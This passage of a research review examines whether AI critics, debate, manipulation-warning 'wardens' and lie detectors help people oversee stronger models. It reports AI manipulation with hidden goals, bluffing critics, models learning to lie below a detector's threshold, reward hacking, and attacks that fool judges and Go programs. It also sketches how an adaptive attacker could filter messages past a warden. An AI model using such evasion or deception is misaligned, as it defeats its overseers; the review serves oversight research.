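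In the update, the judge in the stronger Qwen pair had a recall (roughly the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain some of this drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges mostly just accepted the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check it.

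These critics had no incentive to mislead. A reader of the update objected that a critic that is free to agree is more like an additional grader than an opponent. In training, a critic like Bob is rewarded for getting solutions rejected, whether or not they are correct. The first condition, that the critic has more knowledge than the judge, becomes a danger if the second condition fails, because a more capable critic will lead the judge to wrong conclusions. Consistent with this, the weakened judge at Google DeepMind could not check much and often accepted Bob's bluffs.

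Rebuttals made almost no difference in the programming and logic tests, while Alice's extra turn clearly helped the weakened judge. These results are compatible because a reply has little to correct when the critic is sincere and much more when the critic has learned to bluff. Tests with untrained critics may therefore underestimate the value of the parts of debate meant to counter dishonesty.

### From AI judges to people

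Many of the tricks in these experiments would probably fail against a person. Few readers would accept a solution because it included a remark that the judge was convinced, and capital letters might make them more suspicious. A person can also notice the same trick recurring across solutions, whereas the AI judge stayed fixed and evaluated each solution separately. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters share similar designs and training data, so a gap between people and a far more capable AI could produce different kinds of failure.

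But these tricks worked on an AI judge, and training against human judges would favour tricks that work on people. Writing long messages is a likely candidate, since limits on speed and message length removed AI's advantage in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. However, a short message can still contain a false claim that the reader cannot check.

The judge also has an advantage in mathematics because it can, in principle, work out the answer itself and ignore both sides. A reviewer deciding whether an experiment supports a safety claim has no such independent check, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise on such questions. However, their judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and finding a flaw in the reasoning does not settle that. A reviewer who only had to confirm that a particular step was wrong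 might have an easier job.

Training directly on human verdicts is rarely practical at this scale. The judge at Google DeepMind voted eight times on every attempt, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that one attempt at a long task can take millions of tokens. Developers would have to use a model of the human judge, so training would first produce attacks on that model. Whether those attacks also work on people depends on which mistakes people share with the model. Wen and colleagues' study suggests that some attacks do transfer, since a model rewarded for writing programs that passed two easy tests also learned to write programs that passed the tests people wrote.

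Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI systems to judge the training of their successors, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. Training would then no longer search directly for people's weaknesses, but people would still influence what survives, because designers will keep adjusting the rules until the results look right to them. In mathematics, designers could check the results against an answer key. For tasks without one, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge that takes no part in the training. Such a judge could expose tricks that fooled the weaker one, but not a mistake that both judges and the human auditors share.

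## Do advisers, debates and juries help human judges?

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether AI help improved people's judgement. Private warnings more than halved the success of a manipulative chatbot, and debate corrected many more mistakes than it caused. Suggested answers worked less well, because people who received them caught fewer of the model's errors. None of the experiments included an adversary that had adapted to the defence, so they don't show how well the help would work against one.

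### A private warning

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second AI model that reads a person's conversation with a chatbot and sends the person private notes when it detects manipulation. This "warden" cannot block or edit the chatbot's messages. Each of 120 people made four decisions while talking to a chatbot: which candidate to hire, which folders a coding assistant could open, which strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as steering the person into a poor fund that paid the broker a high fee.

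A warden model, weaker than the manipulative chatbot it watched, reduced the chatbot's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. The rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file access task and 38 in the board pitch task. It fell by only 19 points in the hiring task, a drop that could be due to chance.

The warnings also did some harm. When the chatbot was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden often flagged fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Some of the harm was mild, since people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it the specific files instead.

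Whether the warden is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. It prevents about 35 bad decisions per 100 conversations with manipulative chatbots and spoils about 9 good ones per 100 with honest chatbots. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about one conversation in five involves a manipulative chatbot. If a manipulated decision is ten times as harmful as a spoiled one, the threshold falls to about one in 40. Someone approving changes to a critical system is probably closer to the second case.

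Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models took the place of the people. Manipulators succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. The weak warden was no more capable than the model it was protecting. Its success is encouraging because overseers may have to rely on weaker models that they trust. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the simulations are better evidence that a weak model can spot manipulation than that a person would follow its advice. False alarms also did more harm in the simulations, reducing honest chatbots' success by 14.8 points.

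It is unclear why the warden helped real people. In simulation, manipulators succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only send a fixed alert, so the content of the advice seems to matter. But simply telling the simulated users to be sceptical also worked fairly well. The people without a warden received no warning, so part of the 35-point drop may come from making people more wary. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning gave people some protection when they read it before the conversation.

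### Resisting without noticing

A warning has to come from something that can recognise manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested how much warnings could help if this problem were solved. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. About half of them saw labels in the chat that named the manipulative tactics as the chatbot used them. These people's beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than the other participants' did.

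The 78% figure is close to a best case because the labels came from the manipulator itself. It planned each tactic before writing a message, and the interface displayed the plan. A real overseer would have to identify the tactics from the text. When Smith and colleagues had an AI classifier try this, it barely agreed with two human annotators, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

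*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that looked for manipulation in the text itself, though the researchers had scripted that manipulation. A chatbot helped 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation, and tried to steer them at ten fixed points, for example by praising a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative. When the classifier detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked.

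People followed the manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time with no help and 53.7% of the time with warnings from the barking dog. When they also had to write a reply to each warning, they followed the suggestions 63.0% of the time, which is not clearly different from having no help. Making people think harder about a warning therefore doesn't necessarily make it more effective. Briefing people beforehand also made no significant difference.

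Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% of them never flagged any of the scripted attempts. The warnings changed what people did without making them flag more messages. A team that monitored its reviewers by asking whether they felt manipulated could therefore miss both successful attacks and successful defences.

### Hearing both sides

Debate gives the judge an opposing argument instead of a warning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had only funded research into them and then lost interest.

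Each person chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the person questioned a single copy that argued for one answer, whether or not that answer was right.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
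| Switched from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 58 to 68 | 57 to 73 |

Debate changed the minds of 35% of the people who started out wrong and 11% of those who started out right. Consultancy changed the minds of just over 40% of each group, so a lone adviser was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did. The debate result supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these questions.

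The final accuracy is still low for a choice between two answers. With only 92 judges, the true figure could plausibly be between 47% and 67%. The judges began below 50% partly because the researchers ensured that about half held a false belief about the general topic. Judges who instead answered a question related to the one debated were right 58.4% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing.

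The rules also made lying harder than it would be for a real attacker, because each debater had to stay consistent with an assigned position on the whole topic. On the supersonic question, the dishonest side had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and its opponent could point to Concorde. A debater who could choose its own lie would look for one with fewer consequences that a judge could check.

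### Several judges instead of one

Juries should help if their members make different mistakes. To test this, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiments. A majority vote was right in 45 groups (62.5%), and a vote weighted by each person's confidence was right in 47 (65.3%). The weighted vote had the highest accuracy for human judges in the study, but it was right in only two more groups than the plain majority.

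Individual judges in the debate and group-discussion experiments were right about 61% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 67% of the time. The actual majorities did worse, which could be because some debates misled most of the people who read them, but 72 groups are too few to rule out chance.

Judges' confidence carried some information. Those who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, although they gave only 28% of the judgements. But weighting votes by confidence also lets an attacker gain by raising a judge's confidence, since one judge at 95% outvotes two at 45%. Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate, so a persuasive speaker might gain more from making one judge certain than from winning over a second.

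Discussion didn't help. In one experiment, people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Talking with two AI models, one arguing for each answer, made no significant difference either.

The results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Expanding a panel from three AI judges to seven brought no reliable gain. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably already knew most of the facts.

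Judges in the minority on the AI panels were also more likely to abandon a correct answer than to adopt one. Carro and colleagues told some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one, then had them discuss the debate. On panels of three copies of the same model, minority judges who started from the true belief abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those who started from the false belief switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. On panels of seven copies, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

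The pattern reversed on seven-judge panels that mixed several models, where the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges on these panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not explain the difference. Nobody has shown the same effect in people. If it occurs in people, an attacker would only have to mislead most of a jury, and discussion would tend to remove the dissent that could have been a warning. Recording each juror's vote before the discussion would be an easy way to preserve evidence of that dissent.

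### More accurate, but easier to mislead

In the debate experiments, the judges had no reason to trust one side over the other. In practice, overseers often know that a model is usually right, and it is then hard to do better than simply believing it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew it was correct most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer.

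Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done just as well by accepting every answer without research. Researching an answer made them more confident in it even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. For the answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

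Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the people and the model alone. They found that on factual questions, longer conversations with the model went with worse answers. A simple strategy could explain much of the success: answer if you know, and otherwise believe the model. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers and would have to guess between two options on the rest, while the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. The person alone scores 60%, and the two together score

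0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80%.

The person and the model together perform better than either does alone, although the person has never found a flaw in the model's reasoning. This strategy provides no oversight on questions too hard for the person to answer unaided.

Average accuracy therefore hides the figure that matters most for security. Shi and colleagues separate the two parts. Let q<sub>0</sub> be the chance that a human judge is right when the model is wrong, and q<sub>1</sub> the chance that the judge is right when the model is right. If the model is wrong on a share w of items, the judge's overall accuracy is

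w × q<sub>0</sub> + (1 − w) × q<sub>1</sub>.

Help can raise this total by increasing q<sub>1</sub> while reducing q<sub>0</sub>. This happened when Gemini divided tasks into parts for groups of three raters. The table converts the results into approximate numbers of correct judgements per 1,000 items.

| | Unassisted | With Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini wrong (366 items) | 132 | 80 |
| Gemini right (634 items) | 492 | 565 |
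| All items | 624 | 645 |

The assisted raters gained 73 correct judgements and lost 52, so they were more accurate overall. But an attacker who can make Gemini err chooses items from the first row. If every item came from that row, the raters' error rate would be about 64% without help and 78% with it. At these rates, the help lowers overall accuracy once Gemini is wrong on more than about 44% of items.

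With Sonnet's suggested answers, q<sub>0</sub> fell by a similar amount and overall accuracy did not rise. Both kinds of help also made raters worse at recognising unsafe plans for household robots and similar agents. Unassisted raters caught 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, while raters with Sonnet's suggestions caught 81.2% and raters with Gemini's help caught 84.9%. Assisted raters were better at recognising safe plans, but that helps little against an attacker trying to get an unsafe plan approved.

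Offering raters several answers, without showing Sonnet's confidence in each, did little to prevent this. On a lie-detection task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. On a large set of questions about different cultures, Gemini left only 4% of the parts for raters to fill in, so they mostly reviewed its work.

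The lost corrections were also hard to recover afterwards. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human's answer and the model's, mostly based on how confident each was. Even the best rule for each combination of task and model did slightly worse, on average, than always using the more accurate of the two sources. Raters with Gemini's help reported higher confidence, so the rules selected their answers more often, but this did not make the combined system more accurate.

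The comparison is observational because Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted judgements in separate studies, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random. Some of the difference may come from who took part. The split between right and wrong also depends on the answers the models gave when working alone. On some factual questions, those models could search the web while the assistants could not, so the advice raters saw sometimes differed from those answers. These differences are unlikely to explain all of the drops in q<sub>0</sub>, because the drops are large and similar for both kinds of help, but only a randomised experiment could show how much the help itself contributed.

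### Opponents that had not studied the defence

None of these studies trained an adversary against the defence or searched for the attacks that worked best against it. The manipulator in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment was given a hidden goal, but its instructions did not mention the warden and it had no access to the warden's notes. Smith and colleagues told their manipulator to back off when people resisted. Poonsiriwong and colleagues fixed the timing and type of each manipulation in advance, and the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments argued for positions they had not chosen. The wrong answers in the other two studies were ordinary model mistakes.

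An adaptive attacker could keep its own copy of the warden and send only the messages that the copy did not flag. If the warden flagged 90% of the attacker's drafts, the attacker would need about ten drafts for each message that got through, or about 100 for a ten-message conversation. A language model can produce that many in minutes. The defence would then depend on whether the unflagged messages were still persuasive, and they might well be. The warden has instructions to look for signs such as false urgency, guilt and claims of authority, but Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people.

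An attacker might also set off false alarms on purpose. A chatbot could provoke warnings about harmless remarks until the user stopped reading the warnings, and then begin to manipulate the user. The experiments were too short to show how long people would keep trusting an adviser that was often wrong.

Debate has still to be tested with a dishonest side that chooses its own lie and learns from earlier verdicts. Such a debater would have many successes to learn from. Even when the dishonest side was assigned its lie and faced an honest opponent, 39 of the 92 judges in Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment ended up choosing the false answer.

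## Can the AI helpers themselves be made robust?

Developers can usually defend an AI helper against an attack they have already seen, but nobody has shown how to make one robust to new attacks. Security amplification, which aims to make bad inputs much harder to find, does not solve this because at best it removes weaknesses that came from the person. The assistants, judges and copies are trained models with weaknesses of their own. The clearest evidence comes from Go, where researchers tested several defences for a very strong program and found new attacks that beat all of them.

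### The weaknesses that training adds

An attacker can use whichever flaw is easiest to find. Suppose ten rounds of amplification have made the person's weaknesses so rare that finding one takes 10<sup>13</sup> tries, but the model trained to imitate the final group has a separate flaw that takes only a million tries to find. At 1,000 tries a second, the attacker succeeds in about 17 minutes instead of about 300 years.

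Christiano accepted this limit in an online exchange with Wei Dai. He wrote that amplification "will never fix the vulnerabilities introduced by the learning process", and that any particular kind of model may have a limit on how robust it can become. Repeating the process could spread the problem, because each round builds its group from copies of the previous round's model. If training adds a flaw in round three, every copy in round four has it, so a vote among the copies would not expose it.

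### How clever an attacker to plan for

Dai had hoped that AI safety would not require any robustness to adversarial inputs. Christiano replied that it depends on the attacker. No system can withstand a sufficiently powerful attacker, who could always break the system's physical security. He would be happy with a system that withstood any attacker no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. A system with ordinary security flaws does not meet this standard, because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

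Dai did not see how this limit made the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system: prove that it is secure, or find its flaws before an attacker does. A proof would need a formal definition of "no smarter than the best available AI", which seemed very hard to write. People looking for flaws can't expect to find every flaw that a slightly smarter attacker could.

Christiano thought the only realistic option was adversarial training. In this method, a red team of people or AI systems plays the attacker and searches for inputs that make a model fail, and developers then train the model to handle them. Dai objected that any red team has particular abilities and so finds particular kinds of flaw, and that another AI built with the same computing power might find other kinds.

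He also pointed out that a person has to teach the red team what counts as a disaster. Suppose a crafted contract clause fools both the overseer and the person who checks the red team's results. The red team then gets no credit for finding it, and the developers never train against it.

These objections show that adversarial training offers no guarantee, but it could still be useful. By Christiano's own measure, a defence succeeds if it makes the remaining flaws hard enough to find. Whether they are hard enough depends on who is looking, and during training that is often the system the helper is supposed to oversee.

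### Ability and incentive

FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* bases its subjective risk ratings on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. The main system is the one developers intend to use, and the helper is any model that trains or checks it.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
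| Debate and similar oversight methods | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

When the helper supplies the reward, training strongly favours outputs that fool the helper. Imitation rewards only a close match to the examples, so a trick gains nothing unless the examples already contain it. The nearest equivalent to reward hacking is copying the examples too closely, which is fairly harmless. However, imitation alone takes a model only to about human level.

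Amplification by imitation is meant to overcome that limit. A copy has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the other copies fail. FAR AI still rates the ability to exploit the helper as high, because the model is well placed to identify weaknesses it shares with its helpers.

Auditing tools are safer because the main system gets no reward for fooling them and can't practise on them. This advantage shrinks if developers respond to a failed audit by adjusting the training and trying again. After enough attempts, they may select a system that passes the audit but still has the problem.

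The ratings cover only attacks by the main system. An outsider who plants a misleading clause in a contract can exploit an assistant trained purely by imitation, whatever the assistant's incentives.

### Beating a program that plays better than people

FAR AI and its collaborators found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even though it should be unusually easy to build a robust AI for Go. The best programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the point of the game is to resist an opponent.

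Researchers trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go-playing AI. The adversary could see how KataGo's neural network responded to any position but could not inspect the network itself. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, and then captured the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games, although training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, and a novice can easily learn to defend against its attack.

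This adversary was much weaker than the program it beat, so Christiano's limit on the attacker would not exclude it. Dai had worried about attackers slightly smarter than the defender, but this one did not need to be smart.

The result bears on amplification because KataGo already uses something similar. Before each move, it searches through continuations and uses its network to evaluate the positions it reaches. During training, the network learns to predict the results of this search, much as a distilled model learns to predict the answers of a group. FAR AI's first attack won 99% of games against KataGo without search, but failed once KataGo examined 32 positions per move. The cyclic attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

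More computation therefore removed a shallow weakness but not a weakness in the network's judgement, which the search relied on. The comparison with amplification is imperfect, because the search repeats the same kind of query to the network, while meta-execution is meant to change the input each copy receives. The comparison applies most directly to schemes that add copies without changing the questions.

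### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. In the table, the new attackers face programs that examine 65,536 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay people.

| Defence | Games won by earlier attackers | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | |
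| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The resulting versions never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further, its win rate rose to 92% with only a slight change of strategy. The extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

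Another attacker won 91% of games with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The attack worked less well as KataGo searched further, but it still supports Dai's objection, because developers who had been training against one kind of flaw had missed another.

For the second defence, the researchers repeatedly trained an attacker to beat the current program, then trained the program to beat that attacker. With a modest amount of search, each new version could usually defeat all the attackers it had already faced. The last attacker still beat the final version, winning 90% of games at lower search levels, even though it was trained with about a quarter as much computing power as the program.

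This defence was partly effective. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined eight times as many (4,096).

The third defence tested whether the weakness comes from the type of network KataGo uses. That network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble recognising a large ring. The researchers trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original adversary occasionally beat this program without having trained against it, and a version that did train against it won most games. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two types of network, and Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust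 but still vulnerable.

Self-play is the remaining possible cause. A program that trains only against itself rarely faces an opponent that would exploit its weaknesses. Debate training may have the same problem when both debaters are copies of one model, as they were at Google DeepMind, because both copies may miss an attack that a different system would find.

Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. Known attacks were easy to defend against, but finding new ones took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences in the nine-round experiment. More efficient ways of finding varied attacks would therefore help more than better ways of learning from them.

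People can carry out some of these attacks by hand. In August 2026, the Go champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that deliberately chaotic play can defeat even the best programs, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the earlier results.

Oversight is harder to defend than a Go-playing AI in one respect. The winner of a Go game is clear, so developers can collect every successful attack and train on it. But an overseer who approves a bad contract may never find out that it was bad, leaving developers no example to train on.

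### AI judges under attack

Safety researchers often use AI judges to decide whether an attack has made a model produce something harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from four models under five kinds of attack. Some of the attacks used a judge's verdicts to improve their attempts. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

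Moving the threshold at which a judge called something harmful did not fix this. On outputs from one model, a judge gave a harmful output a higher score than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

The way the researchers selected outputs explains part of this poor result. Labelling everything would have been too expensive, so they kept only outputs that a fifth AI judge had already called harmful. People agreed with that judge on only about 22% of them. The sample therefore left out the many plain refusals that any judge would have classified correctly, and the near-chance accuracy applies to harder cases, most of which had already fooled one judge. The four judges were also specialised classifiers, one of them built on the old Llama 2 model, so newer general-purpose models might do better.

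For security, though, the difficult cases matter most, because an attacker looks for them. In one comparison, an attack that generated many outputs and kept those a judge flagged appeared to be the most successful. It became the least successful once the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms, because it had mostly been finding outputs the judge had wrongly flagged. An attacker could use the same method to select harmful outputs that a judge passes as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which optimised attacks made judges pass every harmful output.

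Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. In one case, a judge's accuracy fell to 17% on outputs that the other three had misjudged. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, it would have been about as accurate on those outputs as usual. An overseer therefore can't treat agreement between AI judges as strong evidence when someone may have crafted the material to fool them.

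### Training with a lie detector

A judge works only from what a model writes, but a lie detector can also use the model's internal activity during writing. This could make the detector harder to fool, because a model has less direct control over its internal activity than over its words. But if developers train a model on labels that depend on the detector, the model could either become honest or learn to evade detection.

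Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this on about 65,000 simulated conversations. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app, and the records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children. Each conversation comes with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. The method works as follows:

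1. Developers train the detector on a small set of replies that experts have labelled truthful or deceptive.
2. The detector screens the remaining replies. An expert checks those it flags, and a cheaper labeller, who tends to prefer a convincing lie, checks the rest.
3. Developers use the labellers' choices to train the main model, as in RLHF.

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with a noisy-choice formula. A lie the detector misses is worth 2 points, the truth is worth 1, and a lie it catches is worth −1. With these values, the simulated labellers prefer a missed lie to the truth about 73% of the time, and prefer a caught lie to the truth about 12% of the time.

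If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen at random is worth on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

Lying earns less on average than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever t, the share of lies the detector catches, is above one third. A model that could not tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore be honest even with a fairly poor detector. But a model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93% of its replies. Almost all of its lies scored below the detector's threshold, so it had learned which lies the detector would miss. With a detector that caught 95%, the model lied in only 8% of its replies.

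Restricting the model's search also helped. With realistic detectors, models lied less than 25% of the time when they learned from a fixed set of replies instead of trying out their own. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model had a similar effect. Both results fit FAR AI's comparison, in which the danger depends on how much opportunity and incentive the main system has to find the helper's flaws.

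In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the original data, undetected lies made up 34% of replies from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion. To compare models fairly, the researchers counted undetected lies using one fixed threshold, so the detector might have caught some of them at the threshold used in training.

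This trend is encouraging, since one might expect larger models to get better at evasion. The larger reward models did become better at capturing the labellers' preference for undetected lies, but the larger models were also less deceptive before the final stage of training, which seems to have outweighed this. The trend might not hold for a large model that starts out less honest.

Developers could also do without the experts once they had trained the detector. Penalising every flagged reply worked about as well as sending it to an expert, even in a test where the detector wrongly flagged up to half of the truthful replies.

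Such false alarms are the method's main practical problem. When the detector's training examples resembled the material it later screened, it flagged less than 3% of truthful replies in most models while catching 90% of lies. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on a different dataset, the false alarm rate for one family of models rose above 30%. At that rate, an expert would have to check more than 300 of every 1,000 truthful replies unnecessarily. An attacker who could make the material unlike the training examples might deliberately cause a similar increase.

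The experiments also made detection easier than it would be in practice. Every choice was between a truth and a lie, and every lie contradicted something in the conversation. Like Wen and colleagues' probe, a lie detector would probably do little against misleading work that a model produces without representing it as false.

### Does a flawed helper matter if the model turns out well?

One reply to these results is that developers don't need a robust helper, because they deploy the main model and discard the helper. The helper only has to be right about outputs the model currently produces. If the model starts to exploit the helper, people will see the strange outputs, mark them down and retrain the helper. On this view, an easily fooled helper makes training more expensive, because people have to correct it more often, but it doesn't make training more dangerous.

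Some evidence suggests that AI helpers can be useful even when they are imperfect. Developers already train useful models with imperfect reward models. In the debate experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate while the judge became worse. Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector was still useful despite its many false alarms.

The argument relies on people noticing when the helper has gone wrong. When people can't judge the work alone, the helper's mistakes may never be corrected. If an output fools both the helper and the person, the developers see a high score and no reason to intervene.

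Even where people can recognise the failures, they may have to keep correcting the helper indefinitely if each correction teaches it about only one variant of an attack. A few corrections may be enough if each covers a whole class of attacks. The Go results look more like the first case, since nine rounds of training on ring attacks did not protect the program from another ring attack. But the Go attackers only searched for weaknesses, whereas a model in ordinary training also has a task to learn, and a penalty for moving too far from its starting point limits which weaknesses it can find.

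Rewarding a model for exploiting its helper might also change the model in ways that later corrections don't undo. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite research in which models that learned to exploit flawed training tasks also became misaligned more broadly. If that happens, repairing the helper halfway through training may come too late to prevent the misalignment.

FAR AI proposes retraining the main model as well as the helper. Whenever developers improve the helper, they return the main model to an earlier saved version and repeat the training, so the final model never builds on rewards it earned by exploiting the old helper. The helper still has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same attack, but the Go experiments suggest that this is achievable. Developers can also compare the main model before and after the repair, since a large difference may reveal an exploit that nobody had noticed.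 Repeating the training costs more, and the method fails if the old and new helpers share a weakness.

FAR AI calls this general approach fault tolerance: developers plan for helpers to fail and try to limit the damage. In 2023, FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transforms the world, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It also suggests keeping auditing tools away from the system they will audit, and using helpers that work in very different ways, so that at least one may flag a problem.

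These measures mostly protect the training of the main model. Some helpers stay in use afterwards, such as the warden that monitors a conversation or the assistant that summarises a contract for a lawyer. An attacker can target them directly, no matter how well the developers trained the model that wrote the contract.
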